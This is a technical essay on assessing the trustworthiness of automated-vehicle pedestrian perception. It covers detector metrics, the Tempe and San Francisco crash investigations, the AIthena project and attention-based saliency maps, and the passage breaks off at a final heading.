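# Combining model, data and sensor measures to establish the trustworthiness of automated vehicle perception

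## How an automated vehicle perceives the road, and what it means to call that trustworthy

Perception is the part of an automated driving system that turns sensor signals into a description of the objects and free space around the vehicle. The signals come mainly from cameras, lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar, which uses radio waves. Neural networks do most of the interpreting. Engineers fit them to a large number of labelled examples rather than writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. The rest of the driving system works from this description, so if perception misses a pedestrian, the vehicle's plans won't account for that person. Calling perception trustworthy means claiming that evidence justifies relying on it for a stated use.

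### From sensor signals to a braking decision

*Sensing and Machine Learning for Automotive Perception* (Pandharipande, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a driving system as a chain from sensors through perception and planning to vehicle control. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the car carries the same sensors as the two small electric cars used to record *nuScenes*, a public research dataset (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019).

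The nuScenes cars have six cameras, each taking twelve images a second at 1600 by 900 pixels. The front camera covers an angle of 70 degrees, so a person 1.7 metres tall appears about 50 pixels tall at a distance of 40 metres. That is usually enough to recognise a person by outline and colour. Distance is harder to judge, because a small figure nearby and a large one further off can fill the same pixels.

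Lidar measures distance directly by sending out laser pulses and timing their echoes. This produces a three-dimensional cloud of points, accurate on these cars to about 2 centimetres at ranges up to 70 metres. But the points are sparse. The unit has 32 beams spread over 40 degrees vertically. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring beams are about 90 centimetres apart at 40 metres, so only one or two strike the pedestrian in a single sweep.

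Radar has the longest range of the three sensors, up to 250 metres here, and it also measures speed from the shift in frequency of the returning wave (the Doppler effect). However, it yields the fewest points, and Pandharipande and colleagues note that the radar data in nuScenes often contain fewer than ten points for a whole vehicle. The Doppler shift captures only motion along the line of sight, so someone walking straight across the road produces almost no shift. Conventional radar processing also discards any echo whose power doesn't exceed a threshold computed from the neighbouring measurements, so a weak echo from a pedestrian can be lost before it reaches a neural network. The three sensors partly compensate for one another's weaknesses, but some conditions degrade several of them at once.

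*Cross Modal Transformer* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a clear example of how a network detects objects from such signals. Its detector, CMT, takes camera images and lidar points together. Separate networks first convert the images and the point cloud into tokens, lists of numbers that each summarise a small patch of the image or the ground. CMT then adds to each token an encoding of where in space its content could lie. This is a spot on the ground plane for a lidar token and a series of points along the line of sight for an image token, where the depth is unknown.

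The detector then uses object queries. Each query is a candidate for an object and starts from a point around the car. Over six layers, the queries gather information from the tokens by attention, a weighted average whose weights the network computes. Two small networks then turn each query into a 3D box and a score for each class of object. The highest class score is the detector's confidence in the box, and the system discards boxes below a chosen confidence threshold. For the pedestrian, the output might be a box labelled "pedestrian", 40.2 metres ahead and 2.1 metres to the right, 1.7 metres tall and moving left at 1.3 metres per second, with a confidence of 0.83. During training, an algorithm pairs each human-drawn box with one prediction and penalises errors in class and position. This training does not guarantee that boxes with a confidence of 0.83 are correct 83% of the time.

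A tracker links the boxes that belong to the same object from one moment to the next. This gives the pedestrian a path, and the system can keep tracking her even if it misses her in one frame. Pandharipande and colleagues divide the planning that follows into three stages: choosing a route, choosing a behaviour such as yielding, and computing a path that the car can physically follow and that avoids the obstacles the perception system reports. If the pedestrian's predicted path crosses the car's, the planner calls for braking, and the control system applies the brakes.

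### Counting mistakes

Most published figures on perception come from benchmarks, which are fixed datasets with agreed scoring rules. One of the most widely used is nuScenes, which contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, or about five and a half hours. Annotators drew 3D boxes around objects of 23 classes in two frames per second, producing about 40,000 annotated frames and 1.4 million boxes. About 12% of the frames show night and 19% show rain, although Caesar and colleagues counted any scene with drops on the windscreen as rainy. They chose the scenes by hand from 15 hours of driving at an average of 16 km/h, favouring dense traffic, rare objects and dangerous situations. Researchers train their detectors on 700 scenes and keep 150 for validation and 150 for the final test.

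A detector can miss an object that is there (a false negative) or report one that is not (a false positive). To count either, one needs a rule for when a box matches an object. On nuScenes the two match if they have the same class and their centres lie within a set distance of each other on the ground. With TP for the number of matched boxes, FP for false detections and FN for missed objects:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

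recall = TP / (TP + FN)

If a test set holds 100 pedestrians and a detector outputs 90 pedestrian boxes, 80 of which match real pedestrians, its precision is 0.89 and its recall is 0.80. With a lower confidence threshold, the same detector might output 150 boxes and match 92 pedestrians, which raises recall to 0.92 but drops precision to 0.61. A car using the lower threshold would miss fewer pedestrians but brake more often when no one is there.

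Average precision (AP) summarises a detector's performance across all confidence thresholds. It is the area under the precision-recall curve, normalised to lie between 0 and 1. The nuScenes benchmark excludes the parts of the curve where precision or recall is below 10%. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over ten object classes and four matching distances (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres), so an mAP of 0.72 does not mean that the detector finds 72% of objects.

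The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) adds the quality of the matched boxes. It uses five average errors, in position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes (whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing, for instance), and caps each at 1:

NDS = 1/10 × [5 × mAP + sum over the five errors of (1 − min(1, error))]

CMT, for example, had an mAP of 0.720 on the test set and errors of 0.279, 0.235, 0.308, 0.259 and 0.112. The five (1 − error) terms add up to 3.807. Adding five times the mAP, which is 3.6, and dividing the total by ten gives 0.741.

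Two studies from autumn 2026 show the range of scores among recent detectors. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists an mAP of 55.0% for a camera detector, 65.5% for a lidar detector and 67.3% to 72.1% for four that combine the two, with the last group tested under the study's own protocol. In *SARFusion*, Zhao, Zheng and Li (2026) report an mAP of 72.5% and an NDS of 74.4% for their own combined detector, compared with 72.0% and 74.1% for the three-year-old CMT. Their table includes only some of the methods on the leaderboard, so it cannot show that progress has stalled.

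Several scoring rules matter particularly for pedestrians. At the loosest matching distance, a box almost 4 metres from the person can still count as a match, and most traffic lanes are less than 4 metres wide. The pedestrian class includes adults, children, police officers and construction workers, but wheelchairs, pushchairs and personal mobility devices are not in any scored class. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), which restates the protocol, adds that the evaluation excludes annotated objects with no lidar or radar return. Failing to detect a person whom only the camera captured therefore does not lower the score.

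Averaging over classes also hides large differences between them. One of the first lidar detectors on nuScenes, in 2019, reached an AP of 68.4% for cars, 59.7% for pedestrians and 1.1% for bicycles, with a mean of 30.5% across all classes. The survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) compared leading methods on KITTI, an older benchmark, and found that combining camera and lidar helped consistently with vehicles but only marginally with pedestrians. When *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) rescored well-known detectors with a measure that gives more weight to safety-critical errors, some of the apparent gains in mAP and NDS shrank.

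### Who is watching the road, and which road

The importance of perception varies with the level of automation. SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary in the field, defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must monitor the road throughout, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *levels of automation* explains. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the entire driving task while it is engaged. At Level 3 a person must still respond to a request to take over. A Level 4 system can manage without a response, and a Level 5 system can do so on every road and in all conditions that a human driver could manage. Takeover requests at Level 3 offer little protection against a missed pedestrian, because failing to detect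 someone does not itself trigger a request.

Every driving automation system below Level 5 has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is designed to drive. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* notes that levels and ODDs belong to features, not vehicles. The same car may have a Level 3 feature for motorway queues in daylight but nothing above Level 2 for city streets. Any claim about how well perception works needs to specify an ODD, because a detection rate measured on dry afternoons is little guide to performance in sleet at night.

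### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, and it can differ between people even when the car's ability to detect pedestrians is the same. A passenger who has had a hundred uneventful rides may trust the car completely, while someone who has just read about a crash may refuse to get in. Trustworthiness is the degree to which evidence justifies relying on the system for a stated use. *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction. It treats trust as partly subjective and, following a draft international standard, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way".

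Some institutions use "trustworthy" more broadly. *Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a policy brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses it for a framework of seven requirements, including privacy, fairness and accountability as well as technical robustness and safety. Those are real concerns, but the narrower sense is the useful one for asking whether perception is safe to rely on, because a detector could meet the privacy requirements and still miss people at dusk.

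Even in the narrow sense, trustworthiness cannot be measured directly. Mattioli and colleagues argue that, strictly speaking, it is not a measurable quantity, since there is no reference quantity to compare it with; people can measure attributes such as accuracy, but must then weigh them against one another. A good result on one attribute is not enough to establish trustworthiness. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* says that NDS "directly supports 'Safety'", but it does so only to the extent that errors on nuScenes resemble the errors that lead to collisions on the roads where the vehicle will drive.

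### Faults and insufficiencies

Two international standards cover different ways a vehicle's systems can become dangerous. ISO 26262, on functional safety, deals with faults, in which electrical or electronic equipment malfunctions. If the lidar's motor seizes, for example, the lidar stops producing a point cloud and can no longer detect pedestrians. Engineers can estimate how often motors seize, install a monitor that detects the missing data, and have the car pull over.

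ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), deals mainly with functional insufficiencies, which are limits of a system that can cause harm even when nothing in it is broken. Suppose fog washes out the camera image and weakens the lidar echoes, and the detector gives a pedestrian a confidence of 0.2. The system discards the detection because the threshold is 0.3. Every component meets its specification, so fault monitors raise no alarm. To find such a weakness, someone has to think of fog, or encounter it, and then test for it. Learned perception is especially prone to such weaknesses because nobody wrote down the conditions under which the network would recognise a person.

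Safety engineers combine evidence about both kinds of danger in an assurance case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated environment. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case.

Such an argument starts from a claim. A suitable claim for perception is that, within the ODD, pedestrians in the vehicle's path are detected early enough for it to stop. How early depends on speed and grip. After detecting a pedestrian, a car travelling at speed v needs a distance of v × t + v² / (2a) to stop, where t is the delay between detection and full braking and a is the braking rate. At 50 km/h, with a delay of half a second and a braking rate of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 23 metres. For the pedestrian at 40 metres, that leaves 17 metres, or 1.2 seconds, in which to detect her. On a wet road where the brakes manage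 only 4 metres per second squared, the margin is about 0.6 seconds. Recall on nuScenes does not measure this margin. The annotated frames are half a second apart, and two detectors that each find the pedestrian in just one of four successive frames have the same recall, even if one finds her in the first frame and the other in the fourth, 1.5 seconds later, when the car can no longer stop in time.

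## Why evidence about the learned model is not enough

Suppose a detector finds 92% of the pedestrians in a test set. To conclude that a car can rely on it, we have to assume that the road resembles the test set, the training data covered whatever the car will meet, the sensors deliver a usable signal, and the rest of the car responds sensibly to the detector's output. Any of these assumptions can be false even if the 92% is correct. Two well-documented accidents show how this happens, and investigators found no failed sensor or computer behind either.

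### From a test score to a safe car

A benchmark score is an average over the benchmark's own scenes, so it applies to the road only if the mix of conditions there is similar. For example, a detector that finds 95% of pedestrians by day and 70% at night has a recall of 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.12 × 0.70 = 0.92 on a test set where 12% of the pedestrians appear at night. For a taxi fleet that encounters half its pedestrians after dark, its recall is 0.825. Engineers call this distribution shift, a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. They can correct for it by reweighting the results if the test set contains enough of each condition, but reweighting can't give a score for fog if the test set has none.

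Gaps in the training data are harder to spot, because the test data usually have the same gaps. The training and test scenes of nuScenes come from the same two cities, the same cars and the same list of classes. Because no scored class includes wheelchairs, training for the benchmark does not teach a network to find them, and the test does not penalise it for missing them. A low error at the end of training shows that the network fits its examples, but not that there were enough examples of the right kind. *Lessons learned and policy recommendations* (Wijbenga, Linden and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in work on robotaxis, where under-represented classes such as cyclists and rare traffic signals kept causing detection errors. Balanced, diverse training data improved robustness more than small changes to the network's design did.

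Even a network with ideal training data is limited by the information in its sensor input. If an empty road and a road with a pedestrian in thick fog produce exactly the same signal x, the network computes the same output f(x) for both and must be wrong about one of them. A better network can extract more information from a faint signal, but it can't recover information that the sensors didn't capture. A perception system may therefore miss people even if its network interprets good input well, because a lidar has shifted on its mount or the car's bodywork blocks the view.

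Finally, after the detector finds a pedestrian, the tracker and planner must still turn that detection into braking in time, so a car with an accurate detector can be dangerous.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own driving system, which included a lidar, eight radars and ten cameras. A human operator sat behind the wheel. Uber's test fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times.

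Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead of the car, which was travelling at 71 km/h. With the half-second delay and the braking rate of 6 metres per second squared used earlier, the car would have needed about 43 metres to stop. The timeline below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report on the crash by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

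| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path; not in the SUV's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and driving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the left lane |
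| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane; the SUV plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path; the software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the SUV's path; the software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the usual behaviour of its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. But whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. With only one position left, it could not calculate a velocity, so it treated the woman as stationary. When a label lasted a little longer, the software wrongly predicted that she would travel with the traffic in the next lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributed to a design that did not account for people crossing away from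 a crosswalk.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software placed her fully in the car's path but still didn't brake. Uber had limited how hard the software could brake (7 metres per second squared) and how quickly it could build up the braking (5 metres per second cubed). If avoiding a collision required more than that, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told investigators it had added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The car covered nearly 19 metres in that second. After the delay, the software would apply its maximum braking only if this could still prevent the collision entirely. By then it could not, and at the permitted rate of build-up the car would have needed 1.4 seconds just to reach full braking.

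The operator looked down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB identified her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

Within the driving system, the woman's label kept changing, the tracker discarded the record of her movement that could have made up for this, and the planner delayed its response. Detecting her earlier would have made little difference, because the system already had more than five seconds to respond. Labelling her correctly and consistently might have been enough. When the software consistently labelled someone a pedestrian, it kept the record of their movement and could predict their path, even if they were crossing away from a crosswalk.

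Uber's own simulation gives this some support. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company replayed the crash data through its September 2018 software. This version identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. However, it also kept the tracking history and no longer delayed braking, so the simulation cannot isolate the effect of better labelling.

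A simulation by Volvo shows that the outcome depended heavily on the planner. The SUV had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, which was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. Yet the simulated car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

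Average precision would have captured only part of the problem. It counts a wrong label as an error but scores each frame separately, so it doesn't measure whether the label keeps changing between frames. It also doesn't measure a one-second delay in the planner.

### San Francisco, October 2023

In the San Francisco accident, the software had labelled the pedestrian correctly for more than half a minute, and some of the worst harm came after the car had stopped. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, released an investigation that included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, with parts redacted, and filed it with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from that material and draws its own safety lessons from them.

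On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise taxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian crossing against the signal walked through the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h and threw her into the taxi's lane. The taxi hit her at 30 km/h, 0.78 seconds after she landed and about 6.5 metres from where she had landed.

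The taxi's software had calculated paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it checked those paths only for conflicts with the taxi's own route. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked and labelled her only intermittently. It commanded braking and steering 0.25 seconds before the taxi hit her, in response to an occupied patch of road that it had not identified as a person.

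Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided this first impact, whereas Koopman stresses that the taxi could physically have stopped. Exponent's own calculation supports Koopman's claim, but only if the software had requested braking at the moment the woman landed in the lane. Koopman's stronger point is that the taxi did not slow down as a precaution in the seconds before that, even though its software had tracked a person who stopped in traffic and whom a car then struck a few feet away.

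What happened next was easier to prevent. The taxi's front bumper had struck the woman, but its software registered a side impact because it relied on an incorrect record of where she was. Koopman explains that the record was wrong partly because she was so close to the taxi that its body hid much of her from the lidar.

The software's response to this supposed side impact was to pull over to the edge of the road rather than make an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but the map had the edge of that lane mislabelled, so the software did not treat the position as a stopping place. After standing still for about a twentieth of a second, the taxi moved off with the woman underneath it, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.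 The taxi stopped because her body was obstructing a wheel, which the software treated as a loss of driving capability.

A more accurate classifier would not have prevented the dragging. After a collision, the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so Exponent concluded that the intermittent labelling did not affect the taxi's response. The dragging might have been prevented by a more accurate estimate of the pedestrian's position, a correct map, or a rule that the taxi must not move after hitting something until a person has checked. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the taxi was already moving by then. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, which Koopman takes as evidence that developers have to look for functional insufficiencies as well as faults.

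Koopman also criticises the taxi for accelerating earlier, from about 9 to 22 km/h, while the pedestrian was crossing its lane. A learned model had correctly predicted that she would be out of the lane before the taxi arrived. Koopman nevertheless considers accelerating towards someone in a crosswalk inconsistent with California's road rules, and the prediction made little allowance for her turning back.

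### AIthena's three strategies

AIthena, an EU-funded research project that ran from 2022 to 2025, tried to address several of these weaknesses together. It covered perception, situational awareness, decision-making and traffic management. Its perception work focused on detecting pedestrians in cities, especially where a missed detection could directly endanger someone. The project divided this work into model-driven, data-driven and sensor-driven approaches.

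To make the detector's behaviour easier to inspect, the partners in the model-driven work added outputs that indicate which parts of the input influenced a detection and how uncertain the model was. These outputs can help an engineer notice that a detector relies on the wrong part of an image, or warn the planner that a detection is doubtful, but they don't add missing examples to the training set.

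For the data-driven part, *AI-based CCAM*, the European Commission's CORDIS record of the project, describes recordings with cameras, lidar and radar on roads and test tracks, and simulations of situations such as crashes. The partners also introduced Data Cards, structured documents that describe what a dataset contains and how well it represents the conditions of use. A reader could see, for example, that a dataset has few pedestrians at night before relying on a score based on it.

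The sensor-driven part combined radar, camera and lidar. AIthena presented the resulting system, along with visualisation tools and open-source benchmarks, at its final event in October 2025.

The project concluded that trustworthy perception "cannot be achieved by focusing on the AI model alone". Wijbenga and colleagues cite the project's tests as one reason, since high-performing models lost considerable accuracy in bad weather or when sensors were misaligned. They recommend that certification require results under a defined set of adverse conditions, including sensor failures, as well as on standard benchmarks.

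The partners drew this conclusion from their own work, not from a controlled comparison. Measuring the value of the combined approach would require comparing the same detector with and without each measure, and checking whether the extra evidence led to fewer missed pedestrians or helped reviewers predict failures. The partners also developed many of the tools they recommend. Their finding that benchmark accuracy doesn't carry over to bad conditions is better supported than the claim that perception needs this particular set of measures.

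The three strategies also do not address much of what went wrong in Tempe and San Francisco, which lay in other parts of the system. Better documentation of the training data would not have stopped Uber's tracker from discarding a pedestrian's history, and adding another sensor would not by itself have changed Cruise's rule for pulling over. AIthena studied decision-making as a separate use case, but an argument that a car is safe around pedestrians has to connect decision-making to perception.

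### What larger models and more data could change

There is a serious case for putting most of the effort into the model. Developers with large fleets can collect many more rare situations than a research dataset contains, and a larger model can learn from them. In AIthena's robotaxi work, balanced, diverse data mattered more than small design changes. The project's partners also argue that vision-language models, which learn from large, varied collections of images and text, can recognise unusual objects missing from conventional driving datasets.

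Research on detecting traffic anomalies has produced a similar result. Fairly simple video models matched or outperformed specialised methods after training on large amounts of video without human labels. Further training on unlabelled driving footage improved them again, even though it required no examples of anomalies. If such results hold for pedestrian detection, developers could close many gaps without first listing every kind of person and situation that a car might encounter.

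Larger models might also help beyond the detector. A network that processes several seconds of video at once could follow an object's motion even when its appearance is ambiguous, which would address the kind of error seen in Tempe. If developers train one network to go from sensor signals to driving decisions, there may be no separate tracker whose rules can discard useful information. But for that network to behave well in an emergency, its training would still have to reward braking when a collision is unavoidable, and staying put when someone may be under the car.

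More data cannot make up for a signal that the sensors don't deliver. If fog hides a pedestrian from every sensor, a larger model can at most infer that the view is poor and slow the car down. That caution would be valuable, but the car still wouldn't have detected the pedestrian. Fixing a blind spot near the bumper may require another sensor or a rule about when the car can move.

Fleet data can also fail to show perception errors, and they include few examples of rare accidents. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian but drives past without incident, its log may contain no sign of the mistake. Someone has to find the error in the recording, or another sensor has to reveal it. The San Francisco collision was the first in which a Cruise vehicle injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving, so the company had little road experience from which its software could have learned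 how to respond. Simulation can supply such cases, but only if someone thinks to include them or a search method finds them.

Developers still need evidence that a new model is better in the conditions that matter. Fleet data can provide much of that evidence if developers keep some of it out of training, check it for missed pedestrians and know which conditions it covers. A developer who claims a new model can handle fog would need test recordings made in fog with the sensors the car will carry, and would have to show that the car brakes in time.

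## Explaining what a detector based its output on

A detector can find a pedestrian by relying on something other than the pedestrian. If most people in its training images are on zebra crossings, the network may learn to treat the stripes as evidence of a person, and it would still score well on a test set from the same streets. The weakness would show only when someone crosses where there are no stripes. To catch such a shortcut earlier, engineers need to know which parts of the input led to a detection.

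The usual tool is a saliency map, a picture of the parts of the input that most influenced a model's output, by some stated measure. A map is faithful if it matches what the model used, but an unfaithful map can look just as convincing. In *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, a review of 84 publications, Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) warn that plausible but unfaithful explanations can lead people to rely on a system too much or too little.

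### Three ways to make a saliency map

Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change if values inside the network changed slightly. Grad-CAM, one of the best known, begins with a forward pass, in which the network computes its output from the input. One layer of the network produces feature maps A_k, grids of numbers that each respond to some visual pattern. A backward pass then computes the gradient of a chosen score, such as the score for "pedestrian", with respect to every number in those grids. The average gradient over a grid becomes that feature map's weight w_k, and the saliency at position (i, j) is

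saliency(i, j) = max(0, sum over k of w_k × A_k(i, j))

A feature map that responds to legs and raises the pedestrian score gets a positive weight, so the resulting heatmap highlights the places where that feature map responded. Explaining each score takes one forward and one backward pass.

Grad-CAM was designed for networks that give one label to a whole image, and it can work badly on detectors. In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) tried it on YOLOv3, a widely used camera detector, and found that the maps highlighted all objects of similar categories rather than only the one they wanted to explain.

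Their own method, D-RISE, needs no access to the inside of the network. It hides random parts of the image, runs the detector again and records how well the original detection survives, an approach that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko had used for image classifiers in *RISE* (2018). To score a masked image, D-RISE compares each box the detector now proposes with the original one:

similarity = overlap of the two boxes × similarity of their class probabilities × objectness

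Overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Objectness is the detector's estimate of how likely the box is to contain any object, and D-RISE omits it for detectors that don't produce one. The highest similarity among the proposals becomes the mask's weight. If a mask hides a pedestrian's legs, the best remaining proposal might score 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, whereas if a mask hides only sky, the best might score 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.77. D-RISE multiplies each mask by its weight and adds the results, so the regions that were visible when the detector still found the object appear bright.

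This takes many forward passes. Petsiuk and colleagues mostly used 5,000 masks per image, which took about 70 seconds with YOLOv3 and 170 seconds with a slower detector on a data-centre graphics processor. The same passes can be reused for every detection in the image, but the process is still far too slow for a moving car.

A detector that uses attention already computes attention weights to produce its boxes, so software only has to save and combine them, with no additional forward passes. *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025) uses the number of forward passes as its main measure of computation because it doesn't depend on the hardware. By that measure, explaining a detector's output with attention weights adds no computation, provided the weights do explain the output.

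### From attention weights to a map

In *Towards Trustworthy and Explainable AI for Perception Models*, Beemelmanns, Sharifi and colleagues (2026) tried this on CMT, the lidar-camera detector whose object queries gather information from sensor tokens. The European Union funded the work through the AIthena project.

Their version of CMT divides the ground around the car into a grid of 180 by 180 cells, which gives 32,400 lidar tokens. The six camera images add 40 by 100 tokens each, or 24,000 in total. Each of the detector's six layers runs eight attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. For every layer l, head h, query q and token s, the software extracts A(l)[h, q, s], the query's cross-attention weight for that token.

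Most queries don't correspond to any object. The software therefore keeps only the K queries with the highest scores, and discards any of those whose confidence is below a threshold. It then averages the 48 weights that remain for each pair of query and token:

A[q, s] = 1/(6 × 8) × sum over l and h of A(l)[h, q, s]

To make one map for the whole scene, the software takes the largest weight that each token has for any remaining query. It separates the lidar tokens from the image tokens, puts them back in their original grids, and enlarges the grids to the size of the lidar view and the camera images. An engineer can then see which patches of ground and parts of each image received the most attention.

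The same averaged weights give a sensor-contribution score. If F_m is the set of tokens from sensor m, which is either the lidar or one of the cameras, its contribution is

C_m = [sum over q, and over s in F_m, of A[q, s]] / [sum over q, and over all s, of A[q, s]]

Each query's weights add up to one, so C_m is simply the average share of attention that falls on that sensor's tokens.

These percentages are easy to misread because the lidar supplies 32,400 of the 56,400 tokens. If a query spread its attention evenly, the lidar's contribution would be 57% and each camera's 7%. A lidar contribution of 50% therefore means that the average lidar token received less attention than the average image token, though it may look like heavy reliance on lidar. At 70%, the average lidar token received about 1.7 times as much attention as the average image token. Dividing each sensor's contribution by its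 share of the tokens would show this difference, although uniform attention is an imperfect baseline because many lidar cells contain no echoes.

The score also may not measure reliance. A query is updated by the tokens' contents multiplied by their weights, so a token with a large weight has little effect if its contents are close to zero. Queries also exchange information with each other between readings of the sensors, and the score doesn't trace information gained this way. Beemelmanns and colleagues illustrate the score with an example detection but don't test it. It could be tested by removing a camera's image and checking whether the detections with a high contribution from that camera change the most.

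### Hiding what the detector attended to

Beemelmanns and colleagues tested the saliency maps on nuScenes by hiding a growing fraction of the input and measuring how the NDS fell. For the lidar they deleted all points in the chosen grid cells, and for the cameras they replaced the chosen pixels with the image's average colour.

The test hides regions in two orders. If a map is faithful, hiding the most salient regions first should quickly ruin the detector's NDS, while hiding the least salient first should do little harm until late. Each run is summarised by the area under the curve of NDS against the fraction hidden. On the scale used, a detector that kept its full NDS of 0.729 throughout would have an area of about 73.

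| How the regions were ranked | Most salient hidden first (lower is better) | Least salient hidden first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 52.19 | 52.47 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.34 | 60.45 |
| Attention, maximum over layers | 12.89 | 65.52 |
| Attention, average over layers | 12.22 | 65.65 |
| Attention, last layer only | 11.21 | 64.61 |

All three attention maps beat Grad-CAM in both tests, and the choice among them matters much less. Beemelmanns and colleagues prefer averaging over layers as the best compromise, but using only the last layer does better by 1.01 in the first test and worse by 1.04 in the second. Subtracting the first test's area from the second's gives 53.43 for the average and 53.40 for the last layer, a negligible difference.

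The large gap between attention and random masking is good evidence that attention falls on the parts of the scene that matter for detection, but weaker evidence about which cue mattered there, such as a pedestrian's outline rather than the bicycle beside her. Hiding the place where a pedestrian stands makes her undetectable whatever cue the network used to find her, so a map that only marked the position of every detected object would probably do well too. The study has no such baseline.

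The test can't validate the sensor-contribution score either. It hides the same fraction of the lidar grid and of every image, so it checks the ranking of regions within each sensor but not the balance between sensors. It also leaves out D-RISE, because running thousands of masks over six images and a point cloud would have taken too long.

### Does attention show influence?

The best-known case against reading attention as an explanation comes from language models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention explains an output, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the attention should change the output. Neither held reliably in the networks they tested.

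For film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and the effect of deleting each word was only about 0.3, where 1 would mean the same ranking. In one negative review, most of the attention fell on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace constructed alternative weights that favoured "was", kept the rest of the network fixed and got essentially the same prediction, so it is hard to say that "waste" was the reason for it.

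Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the network learned its attention together with its other parts, and swapping in weights it would never have computed breaks that connection. They also argued that an output can have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second one doesn't refute the first.

Their experiments support a middle position. On one set of news articles, a network forced to spread its attention evenly performed about as well as the original, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.960 against 0.964, so attention can't explain much of the network's output there. But on medical records of diabetes, a simpler network that processed each word separately scored 0.753 with the original network's attention weights and 0.404 with equal weights. Weights that Wiegreffe and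 Pinter had trained to differ from the original gave only 0.503. The original weights therefore contained useful information about which words mattered, at least for that task. On a similar task about anaemia, the alternative weights worked just as well as the original ones.

Alternative attention weights may also be harder to find in more demanding tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train networks that gave similar answers with different weights. The method failed for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

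None of these networks processed camera images or lidar points, and CMT depends on attention more directly than they do. CMT almost certainly needs its attention, because with equal weights every query would receive the same average of the whole scene, which would carry almost no information about whether a pedestrian was at that query's position. Beemelmanns and colleagues do not test whether a second version of CMT could produce the same boxes with clearly different attention, and that question is still open. They do answer part of Jain and Wallace's challenge by masking parts of the input itself and finding that the attended regions matter.

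### Can the tests be trusted?

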